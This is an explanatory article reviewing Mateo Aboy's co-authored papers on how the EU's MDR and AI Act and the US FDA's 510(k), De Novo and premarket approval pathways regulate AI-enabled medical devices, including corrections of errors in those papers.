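# Mateo Aboy on the regulation of AI medical devices in the European Union and the United States

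## Aboy's work and the two regulatory systems

Mateo Aboy is an engineer and lawyer at the University of Cambridge who studies how new medical technology reaches the market. Some of his work is on medical devices that contain artificial intelligence, such as software that looks for fractures in an X-ray or a watch app that checks the wearer's heartbeat. The European Union and the United States both regulate these products, but they differ in who examines the evidence, how they sort devices by risk and, since 2024, whether a general law on AI applies as well as medical device law. Aboy and several co-authors described and criticised both systems in papers published between 2020 and 2024.

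Aboy is Director of Research in Technology and Law at Cambridge and a member of its Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences and its Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Law (CIPIL). According to CIPIL's profile *Mateo Aboy*, he has doctorates in electrical and computer engineering and in law, and is licensed to practise in patent cases before the US patent office. His engineering research includes biomedical signal processing, which extracts clinical information from measurements such as heart traces. He holds more than 20 patents as an inventor and co-founded APDM Wearable Technologies, a device company that the clinical-trials firm ERT (now Clario) later bought. Aboy gives the same account on his own website.

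### The papers

The comparison between the EU and the US is spread mainly over three papers, each with different co-authors. The views in each paper are the joint views of all its authors.

The earliest paper, *Regulatory Responses to Medical Machine Learning* (2020), is the only one that mainly compares the two systems. In it, Timo Minssen, Sara Gerke, Aboy, Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen examine how regulators will evaluate the safety and effectiveness of devices based on machine learning (software that derives its rules from data). They also consider what else matters when such devices cross borders, including data privacy, bias in the training data, trade secrecy and the difficulty of explaining an algorithm's output. They wrote before the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) began to apply and the European Commission proposed a general law on AI, both in 2021.

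*Beyond the 510(k)* (2024), by Aboy, his Cambridge colleague Cristina Crespo and Ariel Stern, an economist of medical technology, covers only the US. It examines De Novo, a pathway for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no counterpart already on the market. The paper uses records from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that authorises medical devices, to address ten questions. Six are about how the pathway is used: how often companies take it, how the numbers have changed, how many apply directly, how long the agency takes, which kinds of device suit the pathway and whether software makers have turned to it. The other four are about competitors, patents and the pathway's future.

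Aboy, Minssen and Vayena published the third paper, *Navigating the EU AI Act*, in September 2024, a few weeks after the Act entered into force. They examine how the Act applies to AI-enabled medical devices, how it classifies them, what it requires, and what duties it places on the companies that provide them. They also discuss how the Act may affect innovation and contrast the EU's approach with the UK's.

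Aboy also co-wrote three narrower papers. In 2020, Sherkow and Aboy wrote about how a company might combine the De Novo pathway with patents to hold off competitors. The same year, Bradford, Aboy and Liddell examined transfers of health data between the EU and the US. In 2023, Aboy, Price and Raker mapped the patents on medical machine learning, and the AI Act paper relies on their work when it states that companies headquartered in Europe are among the top owners of such patents.

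Since then Aboy has mostly written about other subjects. The publication list in the Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences' *Annual Report 2024-2025* includes his work on the inventorship of AI-assisted inventions, OpenAI's patent pledge, language models in research ethics review, and the governance of quantum technology, including an article in *Science*. A few titles are close to the subject, such as a framework for generative AI in clinical trials and a comment on a European court judgment about cross-border telemedicine. The list has nothing after September 2024 that compares how the EU and the US regulate AI devices, and the law has changed since then.

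APDM and the patents are relevant to the two 2024 papers. Aboy, Crespo and Stern explain how a company with strong patents and a large dataset can use De Novo to make things harder for the firms that follow it. Such a company could benefit from the explanation, but a patent holder would be unlikely to welcome their call for the FDA to watch for the tactic. Aboy, Minssen and Vayena worry about the cost of EU rules to small manufacturers and start-ups. Aboy is a founder of such a firm, which probably makes the account of their difficulties better informed, but the warning may also reflect his own interests.

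### Devices, intended use and risk classes

In both systems, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on its purpose. US law defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or similar article, including its components and accessories, that is meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body in certain other ways. European law has long used a similar test. *Artificial Intelligence in Exams by Image*, an article on the ethics of AI in medical imaging, gives the definition from the 1993 directive, which covers any instrument, software or other article that the manufacturer intends for diagnosis, prevention, monitoring or treatment. The MDR replaced that directive, keeping the manufacturer's intention as the test and adding the prediction and prognosis of disease to the list of purposes.

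This stated medical purpose is the device's intended use. Device law normally does not cover a smartwatch step counter sold for fitness, but it does cover software that uses the same watch's readings to flag an irregular heart rhythm. The intended use can also include who the product is for. Aboy, Crespo and Stern point out that when Apple sought authorisation for the electrocardiogram app on its watch, the comparable devices on the US market were all prescription-only. Apple wanted to sell to anyone, which was one reason its app had no match among existing devices.

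A test based on a product's stated purpose works less well when the product has no fixed purpose. Aboy, Minssen and Vayena give the example of a manufacturer that adds a large language model to a conventional image-analysis device so that the device can deliver its diagnosis in ordinary prose. The model's developer built it for general use and may never have had medical uses in mind, but once inside the device, the model is part of a system whose intended use is medical diagnosis.

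Regulators also distinguish software that is itself a medical device from software that runs one. Software as a medical device (SaMD) serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device, and it can run on an ordinary phone, watch or computer. Software that drives a piece of medical hardware is not SaMD, even if the manufacturer sells it separately. Either kind can use AI. A scanner with a built-in AI algorithm is an AI-enabled device, but the algorithm is not SaMD.

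After intended use, regulators consider risk, which the US divides into three classes. Class I devices have the lowest risk and need only general controls, the baseline duties that apply to every class. Class II devices have moderate risk and must also meet special controls, which are requirements for one category of device, such as a clinical performance test. Class III devices have high risk and usually need premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding US pathway. The FDA has sorted devices into about 1,700 generic types across 16 medical specialties, and a new product normally takes the class of its type.

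The EU sorts medical devices into four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, and manufacturers determine a device's class by applying rules in an annex to the MDR. Rule 11 covers software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa, unless those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, which puts it in IIb, or death or irreversible deterioration, which puts it in III. Software that monitors vital signs is in IIb if a change in them could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in Class I. According to *Exploring Opportunities and Challenges of AI in Primary Healthcare*, a study with family doctors in Lithuania that includes a summary of the rules, most AI devices are in IIa.

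That may be right, but the wording is open to interpretation. OsteoDetect, a program from Imagen Technologies, marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays. It is in Class II in the US because the FDA created a Class II category for it. A manufacturer selling the same program in Europe would have to judge whether acting on a wrong reading could cause a serious deterioration in health. If it could, the program would be in Class IIb rather than IIa.

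### Who decides

In the US, a company submits its evidence to a single federal agency, the FDA, where reviewers at the Center for Devices and Radiological Health authorise the device or turn it down. Many Class I devices are exempt from this review.

No EU agency does the same job. The manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements, then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. It can do all of this alone for most Class I devices, but for the three higher classes it needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent certification organisation that a member state's authorities have designated. Notified bodies charge the manufacturer for the work, and many are private companies.

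People often simplify the contrast between the US and European systems. *Adoption of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Diagnostics in Clinics*, an interview study, describes the FDA as admitting products in the US, while suppliers in Europe perform the assessment themselves. This is roughly accurate for a Class I device, but for a typical AI device in Class IIa it omits the notified body's role, which may determine when the device launches in Europe.

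The arrangement also affects what researchers can find out. The FDA publishes its decisions, so Aboy, Crespo and Stern could review all 374 De Novo requests in its records from 1997 to August 2023. Aboy's work on the European Union has no such dataset. Aboy, Minssen and Vayena analyse the text of the AI Act, and they use the American figure for the number of devices it will affect. They expect the Act to cover most of the international manufacturers with devices on the FDA's list. This is a reasonable guess, since the Act applies to any company that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever it is based, but they do not say how many of those manufacturers sell in Europe.

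### Sector-specific and horizontal law

Aboy's comparison depends on a distinction between sector-specific and horizontal laws. A sector-specific law governs one type of product. The MDR and the US device law that the FDA administers are both sector-specific, since they set conditions for selling medical devices, whatever technology the devices contain. A horizontal law governs one technology or activity in every sector. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, is horizontal because it applies to hospitals and online shops alike. The AI Act is too, since it covers AI systems whether a bank uses them to score borrowers or a clinic uses them to read scans.

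In 2020, Minssen, Gerke, Aboy and their co-authors compared two systems that regulated AI medical devices mainly through sector-specific law. The EU has since added the AI Act, so a manufacturer of an AI device there now has to comply with both the MDR and the AI Act, and with the GDPR if the device processes patients' data. When Aboy, Minssen and Vayena wrote, the US had no comparable general federal AI statute and still relied mainly on device law.

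They argue that most of the problems they see in the Act are typical of what happens when lawmakers impose a horizontal law about a fast-changing technology on a sector that already has its own regime. Two laws may use similar terms for requirements that differ in detail, and a small company has to work out the differences. They describe the UK's approach with some sympathy. The government there issued general principles without making them law and left existing regulators to apply them, each in its own field.

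A March 2026 article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, takes a calmer view. It describes the MDR and the AI Act as complementary and encourages companies to fit the AI Act into their existing quality systems. EU lawmakers have kept both sets of rules for AI medical devices. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these devices remain under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems after the political agreement of 7 May 2026 to amend the Act.

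### How many AI-enabled devices there are

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Bertalan Mesko's institute compiled an open database of such devices before the FDA had one. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, traces the total to the FDA's 4 September update, whose most recent decision was dated 29 June.

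Aboy, Minssen and Vayena put the number at "over 690" in their September 2024 paper. That was the figure at the time, but it already lagged behind the market. Mesko's yearly totals add up to about 865 devices on the current list that were authorised by the end of 2023. The lag is partly due to how the agency builds the list. It looks for AI-related terms in the public summaries of its decisions and, according to the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, waits for a later update to add devices whose summaries are not yet public. The agency does not present the list as complete. A device whose summary never mentions AI could be missing altogether, so 1,614 is better read as a minimum.

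Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the entries, about three quarters, and cardiovascular medicine for 154. Mesko also reports that the FDA had authorised no device using generative AI as of September 2026. The list is weak evidence for that, because in mid-2025 the FDA was still developing ways to identify devices that contain language models and was asking manufacturers to mention such functions in their public summaries.

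Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 went through the 510(k) pathway, which clears a device as substantially equivalent to one already legally on the US market. Another 40 went through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval.

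## How the United States admits a new AI device

Nearly all makers of AI-enabled devices have used the 510(k) pathway, which requires a company to name an existing device, called the predicate, that it considers equivalent to its own. A company with a new kind of device has no predicate. It can apply for premarket approval, as the maker of a high-risk implant would, or ask the FDA to create a new category through De Novo.

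### The 510(k) test

Suppose a company writes a rival to OsteoDetect, the program that marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays, and names OsteoDetect as the predicate in its 510(k). FDA reviewers first compare the intended uses, which match if both programs mark fractures for a clinician to check. If the new program gives its result straight to patients at home, the uses probably don't match, and the 510(k) fails.

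Reviewers then compare the devices' technological characteristics, such as design, materials, energy source and principles of operation. These can differ, as long as the differences raise no "different questions of safety and effectiveness" and the company's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. If the rival program uses a newer kind of neural network, reviewers will want to know how many fractures it misses. That question applied to OsteoDetect too, and the company can answer it with test results. A program that kept learning from each hospital's patients would raise a different question, whether it would still work as well a year later.

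The pathway usually requires no clinical trial because the FDA relies on what it already knows about the predicate, so the choice of predicate matters a good deal. Aboy and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 510(k) devices and recalls, co-written by Stern, which found that companies name an average of 2.6 predicates per submission. Aboy and colleagues say it also showed that companies can choose predicates with questionable safety records, to the detriment of later devices. But the study looked for statistical associations, and companies that pick poor predicates may be careless in other ways, which could also explain the later devices' problems.

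### Premarket approval and the Class III default

Premarket approval (PMA) requires the company to show that the device itself is safe and effective, rather than comparable to another device. This often takes costly clinical studies. Under the legal definition, which the FDA (2026) set out in a February notice, a device is Class III if general and special controls may not be enough and it supports life, is important in preventing serious harm to health, or may pose an unreasonable risk.

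A new device can end up in Class III without fitting that description. Under the 1976 law, any device not on the market before 28 May of that year starts in Class III and stays there until the FDA acts. A finding of substantial equivalence moves it into its predicate's class. Even a harmless device used to need premarket approval if it had no predicate. Aboy and colleagues argue that this discouraged innovation, since companies had good reason to present their products as ordinary and to avoid large changes that might leave them without a predicate.

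Congress created De Novo in 1997 for devices with no existing equivalent. At first a company could use it only after the FDA had rejected its 510(k) for lack of an equivalent device, so even a company that knew none existed had to file a 510(k) first. After the rejection, it had 30 days to request a classification based on the device's actual risk, according to the FDA's *Device Classification Under Section 513(f)(2)(De Novo)* database. The FDA denied close to 63% of the early requests, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Denies Majority Of Requests To Reclassify Low-Risk De Novo Devices* (1999).

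In 2012 Congress let companies apply directly for De Novo classification if they concluded there was no suitable predicate. The FDA issued detailed guidance in 2017, then set binding procedures in *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021). A new device still goes into Class III automatically, whatever its risk, as the FDA repeated in a June 2026 classification order.

When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it puts the device in Class I or II and creates a category for it. For a Class II device, it also sets special controls. Later devices of the same type can use the first one as their predicate. If the agency declines the request, the device stays in Class III. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* page, the company should generally then apply for premarket approval or return with more data.

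### What the De Novo records show

Aboy and colleagues reviewed 374 De Novo cases. No year before 2012 had more than ten, while every year from 2013 to 2022 had more than 20. Companies now choose the pathway deliberately. Of the 180 cases since 2017, 97% were direct requests, made without a failed 510(k) first. Software as a medical device made up 16.3% of the cases since 2017, hardware 53.3% and laboratory diagnostics 25.9%. The software figure includes non-AI software, and about half of the hardware devices were also described as having a software component.

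The paper is inconsistent about the busiest year. One passage gives a peak of 40 requests in 2017, and a later one, referring to the same chart, gives an all-time high of 44 in 2018.

A larger problem is that the paper calls the 374 cases "requests", when they are almost certainly only the successful ones. The FDA publishes its granting orders but does not post notices of withdrawal. All but three of the 374 led to a new product code, the three-character label for a device category, and a declined request would not create one. The FDA also received 96 De Novo requests in fiscal year 2023 alone (October 2022 to September 2023), more than twice as many as the paper counts for any year.

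The paper therefore cannot show how often companies fail. The FDA accepted 83 of those 96 requests for review and granted 37. It declined 18, and the other 28 ended when the company withdrew or did not respond in time. For fiscal year 2024 it granted 29 of 72. A company that can find a plausible predicate is much more likely to succeed with a 510(k). The FDA's radiology office, which reviews much of the imaging AI, cleared 411 of the 455 such submissions it accepted in fiscal year 2024, according to the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026).

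De Novo is also slower than a 510(k). Aboy and colleagues report a mean of 338 days from request to decision, compared with 150 for a 510(k) and 399 for premarket approval. Their mean covers years with very different waits. According to the FDA, requests received in fiscal year 2009 took an average of 809 days, those from 2013 to 2019 took between 239 and 269, and those from 2021, during the pandemic, took 417. A company applying now should expect about nine months, roughly half of which it will spend answering the agency's questions.

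The table shows the paper's averages alongside more recent figures. The 510(k) and PMA times for fiscal year 2023 come from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, and the consultancy Emergo by UL counted the 2025 authorisations. The newer De Novo average includes failed requests, so it is not strictly comparable with the paper's.

| Pathway | Mean days in the 2024 paper | Mean days, fiscal year 2023 | Authorised in 2025 |
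|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 150 | 127 | 3,238 |
| De Novo | 338 | 270 | 27 |
| PMA | 399 | 302 | 41 |

Aboy and colleagues expected De Novo numbers to stay in the range seen since 2017, and so far they have. New requests fell from 96 in fiscal year 2023 to 78 in 2024 and 68 in 2025, and there were 48 in the first nine months of fiscal year 2026.

Aboy and colleagues warn against using the counts in the table to judge how many new devices are novel, because a De Novo grant creates a category, while a 510(k) adds a product to an existing one. The first AI program of its type goes through De Novo, and every later one can use the 510(k). The 40 AI devices that came through De Novo may have created the categories for many of the 1,553 that came through the 510(k).

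Later in the paper, however, they use the same comparison to estimate that about 1% of device innovation creates a new category and 99% is gradual improvement. The estimate holds only if novel devices go through De Novo, but they also complain that the FDA clears some of them by stretching old categories. The FDA counted 124 novel devices among its authorisations in 2025, while De Novo grants and premarket approvals together came to only 68.

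### The Apple ECG app

Apple's electrocardiogram (ECG) app for its watch went through De Novo in 28 days, one of the fastest decisions in the records.

To support the request, Apple ran a study of 602 people at five sites to test whether the app could detect atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm. The study deliberately included more people with the condition than a random sample would have. Three cardiologists judged the recordings without knowing the app's result. The reference was a standard 12-lead ECG, recorded with electrodes on the chest and limbs. Apple's targets were a sensitivity of 90% (the share of people with atrial fibrillation whom the app identifies) and a specificity of 92% (the share of people without it whom the app rules out). The app also had to produce a trace as clinically useful as the matching lead of a standard ECG.

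The FDA then wrote clinical testing into the special controls for the new category. A competitor with a similar app can file a 510(k) using Apple's app as the predicate, but it still has to run a clinical study under realistic conditions. The study must show that the app records an ECG good enough to analyse, and it must report the algorithm's sensitivity and either its specificity or the share of its positive results that are correct. This control sets no minimum score or number of participants. Apple's results still matter, since the competitor has to show that its app is as safe and effective as the predicate.

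Aboy and colleagues confuse two Apple products in one passage. They give the ECG app the file number DEN180042 and describe its category as software that analyses pulse readings taken with light. Both details belong to Apple's irregular rhythm notification feature, which the FDA reviewed separately. The ECG app's number is DEN180044, as they correctly state elsewhere. The error makes it unclear which category they mean when they report five later clearances, three for Apple and one each for Samsung and Fitbit.

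### Competitors and patents

De Novo can make it easier for later companies to enter the market. Aboy and colleagues compare these companies to makers of generic drugs, who rely on the original company's trials. A company with a new drug gets a period of exclusive rights over its trial data, but a De Novo applicant gets none. The applicant pays for the evidence and its competitors can soon use the result, so it may prefer to let another company go first. The incentive to wait is probably stronger for software, which is quicker and cheaper to develop. Followers have the least to prove when the first device needed no large clinical study. Earlier research that Aboy and colleagues cite put about 20% of De Novo devices in this group.

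The first company can also make it harder for later companies to enter the market, because it proposes the special controls for its category. If it already has a large clinical study, it can argue that every later device needs one too. Aboy and colleagues think this could be a particular problem with machine learning, where the company with the most data might persuade the FDA to require a level of accuracy that smaller competitors cannot reach.

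The Apple case supports the first part of this argument, since followers must run a study, but it is weaker evidence for the second. The clinical-testing control sets no accuracy threshold, and the followers named in the paper, Samsung and Fitbit, could afford a trial. Aboy and colleagues do not identify an AI category in which the first company's data kept a smaller rival out.

In medical imaging, the first device may even lower the cost for later ones. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023), writing as FDA staff in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, explain that testing an algorithm without clinicians gives a benchmark for comparing products, which can reduce the need for clinical testing in later submissions. Such a test mostly involves running the software on stored images. A small company would still have to obtain the images, but it might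 avoid recruiting doctors for a study.

Patents are another possible obstacle. In *The FDA De Novo Medical Device Pathway, Patents, and Anticompetition* (2020), Sherkow and Aboy described how a company could patent the main technical features of its device and then persuade the FDA to include those features in the special controls. A competitor would then have to tell the FDA whether its own device has them. Sherkow and Aboy consider a yes essentially an admission of patent infringement. If the competitor says no, the FDA may find that its device is not equivalent.

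Their main example is the t:slim X2, an insulin pump from Tandem Diabetes Care that connects to other devices. Its special controls require a pump to share certain information with any connected controller, and Tandem has patented parts of this communication. In their 2022 book chapter, *IP and FDA Regulation of De Novo Medical Devices*, Aboy and Sherkow add that Tandem owns more than 50 patents on its pump technology. One claims a method of delivering a dose through a remote consumer device, which seems to cover almost any pump that a patient operates by phone.

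But the chapter also reports that the FDA cleared a competing device, Insulet's Omnipod DASH, in the same category. Insulet had stated that its technology was different from Tandem's but met the same performance requirements, and the 510(k) test allows clearance on that basis. Aboy and Sherkow still thought that Insulet might face a lawsuit, though they did not know of one.

The 2020 article probably exaggerates the legal danger. A product infringes a patent only if it has every element of at least one of the patent's claims, or a close equivalent, so telling the FDA that two pumps work in the same way doesn't settle whether one infringes. The chapter more carefully calls such a statement a potential admission. It adds that the drawings and specifications in a 510(k) could help the patent owner prove its case, which seems the more realistic worry. The problem would be worst where the special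 controls and the patent cover the same numbers. Sherkow and Aboy found an example in NeuroSigma's nerve stimulator for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The company's patent claims the ranges of frequency, pulse length and current that the device uses, and the special controls list specific stimulation parameters.

They ask the FDA to check whether each control that a company proposes is necessary for safety and effectiveness, and whether it overlaps with the device's core technology. They also suggest asking applicants whether an industry standard would work instead. But patents can cover industry standards too, as the chapter notes. For example, Tandem's pump uses Bluetooth Low Energy, and a competitor using the same standard needs a licence. Owners of such patents usually have to license them on fair terms, so relying on a standard is still likely to be better than depending on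 a direct rival.

The patent problem is probably smaller for AI software. Aboy and colleagues concede in 2024 that software patents are generally harder to enforce than hardware patents, and that makers of standalone software may have less to fear from the tactic. The main reason, according to the chapter, is that courts and the patent office have found many software patents invalid since the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*. Competitors can also often write a different algorithm that does the same job, though a first company's lead in clinical data would be harder to get around.

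### Whether reviewers examine the algorithm

Aboy and colleagues also criticise how the FDA applies the 510(k) test. They write that its reviewers concentrate on hardware, such as materials and energy use, and do not currently consider the nature of the algorithm. A device with an entirely new algorithm could therefore count as equivalent to a much older one with similar hardware. They mention a digital device for detecting coughs that the FDA cleared with a medical tape recorder as its predicate.

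This goes too far as a general description of 510(k) review. The FDA guidance on substantial equivalence that Aboy and Sherkow quote in their chapter lists software features among the things a company should describe. For medical imaging, Petrick and colleagues report that reviewers want to know the network's architecture, how the developers trained and tuned it, and where the data came from. The test images should come from different patients than the training images, and ideally from different hospitals, because an algorithm can do well on familiar data and poorly on new data. If a clinician has to interpret the output, the FDA generally also requires a study of how well clinicians perform with the device.

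Some of this is compulsory. The FDA has used De Novo to create categories for software that finds lesions during a colonoscopy and software that helps diagnose cancer on scans, each with its own published special controls. Anyone who later files a 510(k) in one of these categories has to test the device against those controls. The criticism is more convincing when a company can place its AI product in a category that predates AI, as with the cough detector, because the controls there may not cover algorithms.

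Petrick and colleagues describe what a good submission contains but do not report how often companies supply it or how often a weak algorithm leads to a refusal. The radiology office's 510(k) decisions for fiscal year 2024 offer some evidence. They took an average of 1.76 review cycles, so reviewers often asked for more information before deciding. Reviewers found 411 devices equivalent and 11 not equivalent. These figures also cover scanners and other equipment without AI, and they do not include the reasons for the 11 refusals.

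Aboy and colleagues recommend that the FDA consider the algorithm and its training data when it decides whether a new device raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. For imaging AI, FDA reviewers already ask for most of that information. It is less clear whether they ever use it to decide that a new algorithm differs too much from its predicate and needs a De Novo request, or only to check that it performs well enough.

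## What the EU AI Act adds to medical device law

Suppose a small American company makes software that checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung and moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's list. The FDA has cleared the software through the 510(k) pathway, and the company wants to sell it to hospitals in the EU. The clearance has no legal force there, though the test results behind it will be useful. The company has to comply with the MDR and, depending on when it launches the software, the AI Act.

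### The X-ray tool under the MDR

The company first works out the tool's class. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is at least Class IIa. The company could argue for IIa because a radiologist still reads every image, so a missed case is only read later. But some collapsed lungs kill quickly without treatment, and a patient whose image the software failed to flag might wait behind several others. A notified body could reasonably put the tool in IIb, or even III. If the company and the notified body disagree, a national authority decides.

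The company needs a certificate from a notified body in any of these classes. It has to write technical documentation and run a quality management system, a set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. Most device makers base theirs on the international standard ISO 13485. The documentation includes a clinical evaluation, which is probably the biggest change for a company used to the 510(k), where it only had to show that its tool was as safe and effective as a predicate. The MDR requires clinical evidence about the tool itself, and the company can use another product's data only if it shows that the two are closely equivalent.

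### The X-ray tool under the AI Act

The AI Act puts the tool in its high-risk category, the strictest for systems the EU allows. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that places the system on the market. Aboy and colleagues describe these duties in *Navigating the EU AI Act*.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system that covers health, safety and fundamental rights. The MDR already makes the company analyse what happens when the software misses a collapsed lung. Under Article 9 the company should also consider, for example, whether the software misses it more often in women than in men, since that could amount to discrimination.

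Article 10 requires the company to assess whether it has enough suitable data, look for biases that could affect people's health, and take account of the places where hospitals will use the tool. This could be difficult if the company trained the software on images from a few American hospitals, because European patients and X-ray machines may differ. Checking for ethnic bias can also require sensitive personal data, which the Act allows companies to use under strict conditions. These conditions are now in Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

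Article 11 requires technical documentation, which under Annex IV must cover the system's architecture, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training methods and data, the computing resources, and the test results. Article 12 requires the software to log events automatically throughout its life. If flagged images stop reaching the top of the list, the logs should help the company find out why.

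The instructions for users must give the tool's accuracy and any known conditions that reduce it (Article 13). The company must also design the tool so that a radiologist can understand its limits and overrule it (Article 14), and make it accurate, robust and secure against attack (Article 15). It must have a quality management system that covers all these requirements (Article 17).

Aboy and colleagues used a version of the Act that predates its final numbering. Articles 6 and 9 to 18 kept their numbers, but many others were renumbered.

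| Subject | Number in the 2024 paper | Final number |
|---|---|---|
| List of product laws, including the MDR | Annex II | Annex I |
| Keeping automatic logs | Article 20 | Article 19 |
| Corrective action | Article 21 | Article 20 |
| Cooperation with authorities | Article 23 | Article 21 |
| EU representative for foreign providers | Article 25 | Article 22 |
| Duties of deployers, such as hospitals | Article 29 | Article 26 |
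| Declaration of conformity | Article 48 | Article 47 |
| CE marking | Article 49 | Article 48 |
| Monitoring after sale | Article 61 | Article 72 |
| Reporting serious incidents | Article 62 | Article 73 |

### One file and one quality system

Aboy and colleagues write that the AI Act requires substantially more documentation than the FDA needs to authorise an AI device, especially through the 510(k) or De Novo pathways. They don't compare the two sets of requirements item by item. For imaging AI, the gap is probably narrower than they suggest, because FDA reviewers already ask about a network's architecture, its training and the source of its data. The X-ray company could reuse much of that material. It is more likely to lack a record of why it made each design choice, or an analysis of fundamental rights.

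A device maker doesn't have to do all its paperwork twice to comply with both the AI Act and the MDR. Article 11(2) of the AI Act provides for a single set of technical documentation, and Article 17 lets the manufacturer build the Act's procedures into its existing quality system. Aboy and colleagues expect manufacturers to add the Annex IV information to their MDR file and keep using ISO 13485, rather than set up a parallel system under ISO/IEC 42001, a general AI management standard. The law firm Taylor Wessing recommends much the same.

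One notified body can also check compliance with both laws in one assessment. Article 43(3) of the AI Act makes the Act's requirements part of the MDR procedure, and Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, points out that joint EU guidance from 2025 (MDCG 2025-6) confirms this. Both laws require reports of serious incidents, but for medical devices the AI Act's duty covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries are still reported under the MDR.

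### Whether Class I devices need a notified body

Aboy and colleagues make an important error in writing that all AI-enabled medical devices are high-risk, and that even a Class I device therefore needs a notified body if it contains AI.

Article 6(1) sets two conditions for high-risk status. The AI system must be a product covered by one of the listed laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require a third party to assess the product. Manufacturers certify most Class I devices themselves, so these devices fail the second condition. Aboy and colleagues treat third-party assessment by a notified body as a consequence of high-risk status, but Article 6(1) makes it a condition. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board use the same two conditions in their joint 2025 guidance.

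An app that uses AI to predict a woman's fertile days to help her conceive would probably be in Class I and outside Article 6(1). But some Class I devices, such as those with a measuring function, need a notified body for that feature and can be high-risk.

A device can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive uses of AI, including triage of emergency patients. The X-ray tool might count if hospitals use it in emergency departments. The omnibus makes clear that a device on that list still follows the assessment procedure in the MDR. It also states that manufacturers don't have to choose third-party assessment just because a product contains high-risk AI, if the product law doesn't require it.

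The mistake affects few products, because Rule 11 puts most diagnostic software in Class IIa or higher. Aboy and colleagues also write that AI in a device is high-risk even when it is only a minor component. That claim was too broad in 2024 and is clearly wrong now. Under the omnibus, AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or better performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. The X-ray company can't use this exemption, because its AI is the device.

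### The burden on small companies

Small companies, which can't spare many people for regulatory work, would find the overlap between the two laws hardest, according to Aboy and colleagues.

Their evidence is a 2023 survey by Carl and Hochmann on how device companies were coping with the MDR. The companies complained of extra documentation, higher costs, unclear requirements and delays caused by a shortage of notified bodies. Companies of every size found the MDR difficult, but it often overwhelmed small ones, and Carl and Hochmann describe the new requirements as a threat to small companies' existence. The effects included smaller product ranges, new products that never reached the EU market and existing ones that left it.

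This is useful evidence about the MDR, although it comes from companies that would benefit from lighter rules. It can't show how much the AI Act will add, which nobody can measure until the Act's high-risk duties for devices begin to apply.

Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation in Dresden, has taken the more relaxed view that companies used to the MDR face similar requirements under the AI Act. The single file and the shared quality system support this view. A company that already documents its risks, tests and complaints for a notified body will have to extend those records but won't have to start from scratch. The X-ray company is in a worse position because it has never dealt with the MDR and may have to learn both laws at once.

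Aboy and colleagues also answer their own concern by observing that many developers already follow the practices the Act requires, judging by published research and open-source projects. They add that compliance could bring a competitive advantage if it makes doctors and patients more willing to trust a product. They offer no evidence that it does, and they mention research that criticises the Act for confusing trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Any advantage would also be limited inside the EU, where every competitor with a similar new product has to meet the same requirements.

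### The shortage of notified bodies

Even a well-prepared company can't launch the X-ray tool until a notified body has time to assess it. Aboy and colleagues note that the EU extended the MDR's deadlines because notified bodies lacked capacity. They expected the AI Act to require a significant increase in that capacity, partly because Class I devices would also need assessment.

Most Class I devices won't need assessment by a notified body, so the Act should add few devices to the queue. It will still add work to each assessment, because notified bodies will have to examine the training data, logging and human oversight. They need staff who can do this, and they must be officially designated under the AI Act. In an interview in *Europe strikes first* (Busch, 2024), Minssen complained that regulatory bodies lacked guidance, capacity and expertise. He added that the Act's measures to help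 small companies would also take a lot of regulatory capacity.

The omnibus deals with part of this problem. Notified bodies for medical devices can assess high-risk AI under their existing designation if authorities have already checked their independence and expertise against certain requirements of the AI Act. These bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. A body also seeking designation under device law can make a single application for both only if device law provides for one.

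That deadline falls about six months before the AI Act's duties for devices begin. If authorities are slow to process the applications, manufacturers could face a new bottleneck just when they need certificates. Team-NB has warned that its members may need a new designation under the AI Act.

### Europe's position in medical AI patents

Aboy and colleagues also ask whether the Act could undermine Europe's position in medical AI. They rely on the 2023 patent study by Aboy, Price and Raker, in which European companies are among the top patent owners, and take this as a sign of some European leadership in invention.

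The study supports that modest description, but it was published before the Act became law, so it can't show what the Act will do. Patent ownership is also a poor way to assess the concern about small companies, because the top patent owners are usually large corporations. These can afford regulatory departments and might even gain if the rules keep smaller rivals out. An American company selling in the EU has the same duties under the Act as a European one, although a European start-up probably depends more on the EU market.

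A company can also invent a device in Europe and launch it in the US first. If that happened often, European patenting might stay strong while European patients waited longer for new devices. Aboy and colleagues suggest comparing patenting before and after the Act takes effect. That would be worth doing, but launch dates and withdrawals would test the harm they describe more directly.

### The simplification proposals

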